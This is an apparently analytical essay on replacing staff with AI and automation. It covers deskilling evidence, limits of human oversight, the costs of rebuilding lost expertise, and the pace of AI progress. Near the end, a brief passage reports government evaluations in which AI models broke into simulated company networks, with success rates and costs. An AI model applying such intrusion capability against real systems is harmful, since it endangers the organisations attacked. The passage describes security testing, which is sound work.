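With so few cases, the best evidence comes from comparisons within them. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 85% of the findings that the software made alone and 44% of those that an investigator also handled. This suggests that the investigators helped, although work was not assigned at random and they may have received the clearer cases. A reversal rate of 44% is also terrible. Investigators could apply the same decision rules as the software, including the one that treated silence as fraud, and would then make the same errors. Having staff to check decisions protects people only when those staff have the information, time and authority to disagree.

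The contrast in who loses from errors is more convincing, because it explains why organisations reacted at such different speeds. Tesla and AT&T lost output or annoyed paying customers when their machines failed. The benefit agencies could gain from mistakes, at least for a while. Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. This gave officials little reason to look for false accusations, though it doesn't mean they wanted them.

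Visible errors alone are not enough for an organization to recover from failed automation. Canada's Phoenix pay system produced plenty of them, but the government no longer had the staff who could take over. Indiana and Tesla also had clear evidence of trouble, but they still had people who knew how to do the work. The cases are consistent with the idea that recovery requires both errors that show up quickly and another way to do the work, though five or six examples can't prove it.

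The evidence for gradual introduction as a safeguard is weaker. AT&T took almost sixty years to convert its network, but mostly because of cost. Indiana began with 12 counties, found serious problems there, and still extended the system to 47 more.

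## What happens to human skill and oversight?

After its cuts, the imaginary insurer expects ten handlers to settle the claims its system can't handle, catch the system's errors and take over if it fails. These jobs become harder when people no longer do the ordinary work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

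### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest.

Operators who stop controlling a process by hand get worse at it. An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched the process for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Yet the operator takes over only when something is wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

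The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time for that. Automatic control can make things worse by compensating for a growing fault until the fault is too large to control.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which little happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because they can copy figures without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is odd to ask a person to judge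 those decisions.

The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control, apparently because they wanted the practice. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

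### Taking over from a machine

Bainbridge did not measure the size of these effects. In the 1990s Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested one of them with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People who had kept more control over the task understood it better. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from doing the task to watching it. Later studies of how much automation is too much had "somewhat mixed results", according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

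Airline pilots are a useful test case because they are highly trained and use automation every day. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

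The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing with no significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments. When one altimeter went wrong, 12 pilots followed it more than 300 feet off course, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off.

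Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that these pilots used to do better. Navigating and diagnosing faults may be harder than steering. But all 16 had trained thoroughly in the older navigation method and none still practised it, which makes some loss of skill likely. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Claims handling is more like diagnosing a fault than steering, so the pilots' good steering gives the insurer little reason to expect its claims handlers to keep their skills.

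### The colonoscopy dispute

The most widely discussed evidence about modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. The centres used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after it was introduced.

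In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That is more plausible than losing decades of skill in three months, and lost motivation and focus might be easier to restore.

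But the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra workload might explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether he was right.

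The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, still below the earlier unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, something else may have lowered both this rate and the later unaided one, such as busier clinics or a different mix of patients. Comparing only the examinations done after the AI arrived would still make it look useful, at 25.3% with it and 22.4% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. If so, this would be apparent confirmation, in which the AI beats unaided doctors partly because using it has made them worse.

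*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since suggested the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

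| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two studies also differ in what they counted and how they used the AI. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it, and may have made less effort on the days without. It is still unproven that a few months of AI use harms experienced doctors. Neither study tested what happens after years of relying on AI, or to a doctor who never learned to work without it.

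### Who trains the next reviewers?

New claims handlers learn on simple claims, and the insurer's system now settles those. Suppose that one in ten of the remaining handlers leaves each year and the insurer trains nobody. After seven years, about half are left. If a new handler needs three years to become good at difficult claims, the insurer has to start hiring three years before it runs short, while it still has enough handlers and is saving on wages.

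There is some evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, so struggling firms cutting all kinds of staff don't explain the fall. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) found that American firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI later employed fewer juniors than similar firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

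Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Job advertisements for software developers began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Interest rates were rising, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law had made software development more expensive. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that AI had not discernibly disrupted the American labour market as a whole by autumn 2025. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to the records of 25,000 workers and found almost no effect on pay or hours. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that fewer young people were getting jobs in exposed occupations.

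These findings conflict less than they appear to, because people in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and their prospects could worsen without much effect on national totals. The cause of the decline matters for judging whether belief in AI is driving it. It matters much less for the supply of future reviewers, because a beginner whom nobody hires in 2026 will not be an expert in 2033, whether AI or interest rates were to blame. A fall of 13% would shrink that supply without ending it, but an employer that stops hiring beginners altogether would no longer train any future reviewers itself.

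### Three minutes a claim

Skilled reviewers can't do much without enough time. Suppose the insurer receives 1,200 claims a day and each handler has six hours to review them. A careful check takes 9 minutes. The system gets one claim in ten wrong, and correcting an error takes another 30 minutes, so the average is 12 minutes a claim. Forty handlers have 14,400 minutes a day, exactly enough to review every claim, but ten have only 3,600, or three minutes a claim.

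The insurer could ask the ten handlers to review a quarter of the claims properly. If it instead tells them to approve all 1,200, almost none will get a careful check, even though each will have a person's name on it. Correcting the day's 120 errors would take 3,600 minutes, the handlers' entire combined working day, even if they could find the errors instantly.

Measuring handlers by the number of claims they clear also discourages them from making corrections, even if no manager forbids it. A handler with 120 claims to clear can approve one in a few seconds, but correcting one uses up the time allowed for ten.

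A reviewer also needs a way to reach an independent answer. Michigan's investigators could repeat the software's errors by applying the same rules. A handler who reads the system's decision and reasons before looking at the file may also repeat its errors. One remedy is to have handlers settle a random sample of claims before they see the system's decisions. This is slow, but it gives them practice as well as an independent view.

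### Twice the code, fewer readers

Software development provides the best recent measurements of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI.

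The company reached its target in ten months. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, though the researchers conservatively estimate that AI itself raised output by about half. Total changes more than tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes.

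The percentages hide how the amounts changed. This table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People were commenting on more code than before, so they were still paying attention. But about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

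The quality measures did not get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly causes quality to collapse. It is stronger evidence than the insurer's falling error count, because customers often notice broken software even if no reviewer has read the code.

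The study doesn't show that the code was as good as before. Bug fixes grew faster than other changes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as security flaws or code that is hard to maintain. Few employers have such favourable conditions as this company, which gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

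Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their sample of public code from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. People often instructed an agent instead of judging the code themselves, so a count of reviews can overstate human oversight. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the public code of 224 organisations working on AI, found a smaller difference, typically 8.1 percentage points, between the review rates of AI-assisted and other changes. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so some of the apparent effect of AI may come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review.

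Using AI to review code as well doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the claim that this removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review. That saves time, but reviewers who rely on an AI's explanation of AI-written code have a less independent view of it. Most seem aware of the risk, since 89% said they check whether AI comments are valid.

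### Oversight on paper

Many governments respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because people assume that somebody will catch the errors. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, requiring them to show that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they use either.

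Green's argument means that a person's presence shouldn't count as a safeguard until somebody has measured how many errors that person catches, for example by planting known errors. Oversight can still be useful, since reviewers catch many errors when they have the time and information, as the forty handlers did.

When oversight fails, the nearest human operator can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers. A handler who had three minutes to approve a claim may have to explain an error that forty people with four times as long per claim would have caught. Managers who blame the handler will retrain or replace them and leave the workload alone.

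The European Union's AI Act contains the most prominent legal duty to keep AI under human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

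This is better than requiring only a signature, because overseers need the power to refuse. But the Act does not set a maximum caseload, a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time, and the duty's effect will depend heavily on whether any does. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a postponement agreed that year moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It would probably not cover the imaginary insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses includes only life and health insurance.

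### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people regret that telephone companies no longer have thousands of staff who can connect calls by hand. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of mental arithmetic, where losing speed matters little because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about AI systems that write and reason, because these are less reliable and the skills at risk, such as critical thinking, are also needed to judge the systems' output.

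The first part of that worry will weaken if AI becomes more reliable. The second is harder to dismiss, but it applies only where people still have to judge the output or take over. An insurer could reasonably let its own handlers' skills fade if its system had worked well for several years and another firm was ready to step in. But an organisation may not know which skills it still needs, and one accounting firm found out only after it had switched its system off.

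Workers can also learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggestions from an AI assistant. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, and by much more among beginners. Workers who had used the assistant kept some of the improvement during outages, which suggests they had learned from it.

The way people use AI seems to affect whether they learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different forms of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that none of them could use AI for. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm. A trainee handler who drafts a settlement and then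 compares it with the system's answer is more like the students who had hints, while one who only approves the system's drafts is more like those who had the ordinary chatbot. The two trainees may look equally productive until the system is switched off.

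## Can an organisation go back?

Suppose an audit finds that the imaginary insurer's system is settling claims badly. The insurer can return to the old way of working only if three conditions are met. Its contracts and its regulator must allow it to stop using the system. It must be able to get its data out in a usable form and have something else, even a spreadsheet, to run the process. And it must have people who can take over the work before the delay causes serious harm.

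Lawyers and engineers check the first two. But a stop button, of the kind the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, doesn't ensure that anyone will be available to settle claims the next morning. Canada's government was free to abandon its Phoenix pay system but no longer had enough pay advisers to manage without it.

The time limit matters as much as the number of people. Suppose 1,200 claims arrive each working day and a handler can settle 30 by hand. Forty handlers can just keep up, but ten can settle only 300 a day, so the backlog grows by 900 a day. If the insurer needs six months, or about 125 working days, to get thirty experienced people back, 112,500 claims will be waiting when they arrive. The restored team of forty can only stop the backlog growing. Ten extra handlers would need another 375 working days, about a year and a half, to clear it. A real insurer would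 probably lower its standards before the backlog got that large, perhaps by paying small claims unchecked, which would also cost it money.

### What rebuilding costs

The rebuilding cost, K, is why an organisation may keep a system it would no longer adopt. K has at least five parts, and only hiring and training are easy to budget for.

Hiring is cheap while the former staff are still looking for work and expensive once they have settled into other jobs. How long training takes depends on how many experienced people remain to teach. If each can train two newcomers at a time and a course takes six months, ten handlers need a year to train thirty newcomers. Two handlers would need four years, unless the first newcomers started teaching. Cutting the last few experienced people can therefore raise K much more than cutting the first few.

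Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have never written down. TechSpot reports that experienced engineers left Ford with knowledge built up over many product cycles, and that much of it never reached the data used to train the company's AI systems. A company can recover such knowledge through hiring only if some of the people who hold it are willing to return.

A firm may also have no account of how its staff reached past decisions, even if every decision is on file. The cost of lost trust is the hardest to estimate. Former employees may refuse to return to an employer that dismissed them, and customers who have seen mistakes may want proof that the new staff are competent.

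### An accounting firm switches its software off

The best-documented case of this kind comes from a firm in Finland. In November 2016, researchers were interviewing its staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task their old software used to do. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave a first account. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 25 interviews with 16 people, including the software's supplier and an official of the national accountants' association. The papers differ on some details, such as how long the firm had used the software, which the later paper puts at seven years.

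The task was fixed-asset accounting, which means working out how much value a client's buildings, machines and cars lose each year. A company's accounts and its tax return can show different figures for the same asset. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace.

From 2008 the software did nearly all of this. Accountants entered an asset's price and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated the figures, filled in forms that matched the tax office's own, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It rarely made mistakes. The accountants stopped reading its explanations and paid little attention in training sessions on tax law, since the supplier would update the program anyway. They submitted its reports unchecked, although they were legally responsible for them. Managers appointed one "key user" to keep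 everyone's knowledge current, but never tested whether it was current.

In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify its IT. The accountants had asked for certain features but couldn't list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old program did. One accountant recalled that the firm had turned down a "luxury feature", which proved to be the function that allocated depreciation differences. The key user disliked the change and left. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody at the firm had known to make the allocations.

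The firm had to hire consultants from the supplier whose software it had just dropped. Its accountants studied tax rules and the old manual, looked up past clients in an offline copy of the program, and copied the program's forms into Excel to work out how it calculated its figures. They wrote instructions for the next person. Managers ran workshops and made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Recovering this one task had taken about two years, even though most of the staff still worked there, the old records had survived and the supplier was willing to help.

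Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with two feedback loops. In the first, relying on the software made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention to the task and lost skill. Doing the work by hand then seemed even more burdensome, which gave them another reason to rely on the software. In the second, good results gave managers no reason to enforce training. While the software works, neither loop causes an error that anyone would notice.

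The evidence is limited because only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, they were describing events from memory, and nobody had measured their ability beforehand. One accountant had never done the task without the software, so she had failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it.

A sceptic could also argue that the firm's only mistake was to abandon software that worked. The accounting manager was glad that know-how was returning but thought profit margins were too thin for anything but more automation. The case gives little reason to think the firm should have kept doing the work by hand. But the firm didn't know how hard it would be to manage without the software until it had given it up, and it could have been forced to do so if the supplier had gone out of business or tripled its prices.

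### Capability debris

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives this problem a name. AI debris is whatever remains in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system and continues to affect its decisions, its legitimacy and what it is able to do. Frimpong describes six kinds, including damaged trust, unresolved responsibility and lasting harm to disadvantaged people. "Capability debris" is the loss of human judgement and expertise, which does not return when the system goes. ("Capability" here refers to people, so the term means lost human capacity.)

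Two of the other kinds of debris make rebuilding harder. Procedural debris is the routines and categories that grew up around the system, and data debris is the system's past output, which remains in the records as if it were correct. If the insurer rehired its handlers, they would look up earlier cases for guidance and find thousands of settlements that the system had made, and new trainees would learn from those settlements.

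The idea is useful, but the paper adds little evidence for it. Frimpong cites the 2018 study of the Finnish firm for the claim that expertise does not return by itself, so the paper isn't independent evidence for that claim. Its two illustrative cases don't supply the missing evidence either. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that was biased against women, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how three years of using it affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, is well documented, but the documents mostly concern the harm to families and to trust in government.

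### Three companies that changed course

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts within weeks, when it had barely begun to lose the workers and so had almost nothing to rebuild. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees choose between staying in their roles, moving to another and leaving.

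In early 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but it began adding people again in 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that quality had fallen because the company had given too much weight to cost, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna planned to recruit remote workers with flexible hours, such as students.

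But Klarna still had human agents, most of them supplied by outside contractors. By Siemiatkowski's account, the number of agents had fallen from roughly 3,000 to 2,000, so the company could expand an existing service. The AI assistant also kept its share of the work. Changing the balance between people and AI in this way is much easier than rebuilding a human service from scratch.

Accounts of Ford's experience conflict. Many reports, including Forkast's, say that Ford rehired some 350 engineers after its AI fell short. The company's own statements vary:

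- In a press release on 25 June 2026, Ford (2026) wrote that it had "hired roughly 300 veteran engineers", and did not mention AI.
- On a press call the day before, executives gave the figure as 350 over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers, according to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said "We brought back technical specialists".
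- A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that Ford had "hired more than 350".
- A later statement, quoted by Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, described the same number as added "through internal promotions or new talent".

The account that fits these best is that Ford added about 350 experienced engineers between roughly mid-2023 and mid-2026, by rehiring some, recruiting others from suppliers and promoting some of its own staff. Ford has not published a breakdown, so the number it rehired is unknown, but it must be below 350. The 50 or so engineers missing from the press release may be the ones Ford promoted, though that is a guess.

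Ford's statements also don't show that it dismissed these engineers because of AI. Charles Poon, the vice-president who spoke about the mistake, was vague about why experienced people had left, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and carmakers have many reasons to cut staff. Poon did say that Ford had mistakenly believed that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. So Ford lost expertise and expected too much of AI, but nobody has shown that it lost the expertise because of those expectations.

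It is also hard to say how much the engineers achieved. Ford rose from 15th place in 2023 to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. But over the same period it reorganised its engineering and manufacturing, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders there and overhauled its software testing. The biggest improvement was in infotainment, which probably owes more to software testing than to veteran hardware engineers. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership. Ford had also issued 51 recalls in 2026 by late June, more than any other American carmaker.

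Like Klarna, Ford restored human capacity but kept using AI. It has more than 1,000 AI cameras checking parts in 33 plants, and the veterans train younger engineers and help improve its AI tools.

### Do markets correct the mistake?

An optimist could read these cases as a market working normally, in which firms tried something, learned that they had gone too far and hired people again. Two surveys seem to support this reading. Robert Half found that 34% of Canadian employers that had cut jobs early in their adoption of AI had since restored those jobs or very similar ones, according to HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*. In a survey by Careerminds, 32.7% of companies that had made AI-led layoffs had already rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles. Robert Half fills vacancies and Careerminds helps employers manage layoffs, so both benefit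 from interest in the subject.

A pessimist would reply that people hear only about reversals where rebuilding was still cheap. A restoration rate of about a third fits both views. If 100 firms cut staff, 34 of them by mistake, and all 34 rehired, a survey would find 34 reversals. It would find the same number if 68 had made a mistake but only half of those could afford to rehire. In either case, the survey would not show whether the other 66 firms were satisfied, unaware of their errors or unable to afford a return.

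The cases with enough detail to compare lean towards the pessimist:

| Organisation | Who could take the work back | How long rebuilding took |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | The same employees | About a month |
| Klarna | Existing contractors and new flexible staff | Began within about 15 months of the 700-agent claim |
| Finnish accounting firm | The same accountants, with the old supplier's help | About two years for one task |
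| Ford | Former staff, suppliers' engineers and promoted staff | About three years |
| Canada's federal payroll | Mostly new advisers | Still dependent on Phoenix after ten years |

Rebuilding took longer where fewer of the original people were available and the work was harder to learn. Five cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a rule, and the organisations differ in many other ways. The payroll case, for instance, is far larger than the bank's, which involved 45 jobs. But the table suggests that the bank's quick apology is a poor guide to what would happen at an organisation whose experts had been gone for five years.

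A better test would compare occupations. If markets correct mistakes reliably, firms with equally disappointing AI should rehire at similar rates whether the job takes three weeks or three years to learn. If the pessimist is right, they should often rehire call-centre agents but rarely rehire specialists. Survey firms could easily record how long the job takes to learn and ask employers that didn't rehire whether they would have done so if it had cost nothing.

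Even when a market corrects a mistake, the delay may harm other people. The Commonwealth Bank workers spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs, and Klarna's customers had worse service in the meantime.

### When every car needs help at once

An organisation can keep skilled people and still have too few in an emergency. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. The driverless taxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service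 that evening.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten helpers can together handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute, and the helpers look underemployed. If 50 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait half an hour. Twice as many helpers could handle only 40 requests a minute, so the queue would still grow.

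Waymo told an American senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when cars need help at unrelated moments, but in a blackout many need it at once. The insurer has the same weakness, because a hailstorm could bring in a month's claims in two days. Many would be for unusual damage that the system handles badly, and the ten remaining handlers would be busiest when their help was most needed. The problem is even worse when many organisations depend on the same system.

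Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations. This is sensible because reducing the need for help can work better than hiring helpers who are idle for most of the year. But it prepares the cars for the kind of emergency that has just happened, and the next one may raise a different question that only a person can answer.

### Duties to keep a fallback

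Some industries already have to plan how they would stop using a system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to Google's research programme of the same name) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When an outside supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business. The firm must document this plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically, and its contract with the supplier must allow for an adequate transition period.

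If the imaginary insurer were in the EU and bought its claims system from a supplier, these rules would probably cover it. They deal well with legal permission and technical ability but do less about people, because the insurer could comply by planning to move from one supplier's AI to another's. That plan would protect it if the first supplier went bankrupt, but not if AI systems in general proved too unreliable for its difficult claims. An insurer that had built its own system would not need such an exit plan, though it would still have general duties to keep its business running.

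There is little public evidence yet on whether these exit plans work. Phoenix, whose contingency plan nobody had tested, is a reason to doubt plans that exist only on paper.

Aviation regulators have tried to preserve the skill. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a safety notice encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. European regulators gave similar advice. The American notice was voluntary, and three years later the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had not ensured that airlines were following it and could not tell how often their pilots flew by hand.

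Binding rules followed, and since March 2019 American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speeds, without reliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. This is much closer to a duty to keep fallback capacity, because pilots must practise flying by hand. Its effect on accidents is hard to measure, since fatal airline accidents are rare and every airline had to comply by the same date.

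What people practise matters too. Casner and colleagues tested Boeing 747 pilots and found them weaker at navigating and diagnosing faults than at steering. Extra hand-flying on a clear day, with the navigation computer still on, would therefore mostly have exercised their steering, the skill they had kept.

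## Does fast AI progress justify early replacement?

The best argument for cutting staff early is that the system will soon improve. A capability claim that is false in January may be true by December if the supplier releases a stronger model. A board that expects this might accept a year of extra errors in exchange for the savings. The cut would be premature, since nobody has shown that the system is reliable, but it could still be a good bet.

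Events in 2026 support this argument. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI also built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

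Research skill has improved quickly too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model proposes each experiment, a separate AI coder (the same one in every run) carries it out, and the model interprets the result. The score depends on how much computing time the model needs to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. At that pace, models would go from a tenth of an expert's efficiency to matching it in about ten months.

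Reliability can also rise fast. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A board that assumed reliability would not improve for a year would probably be wrong.

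### A test is not a job

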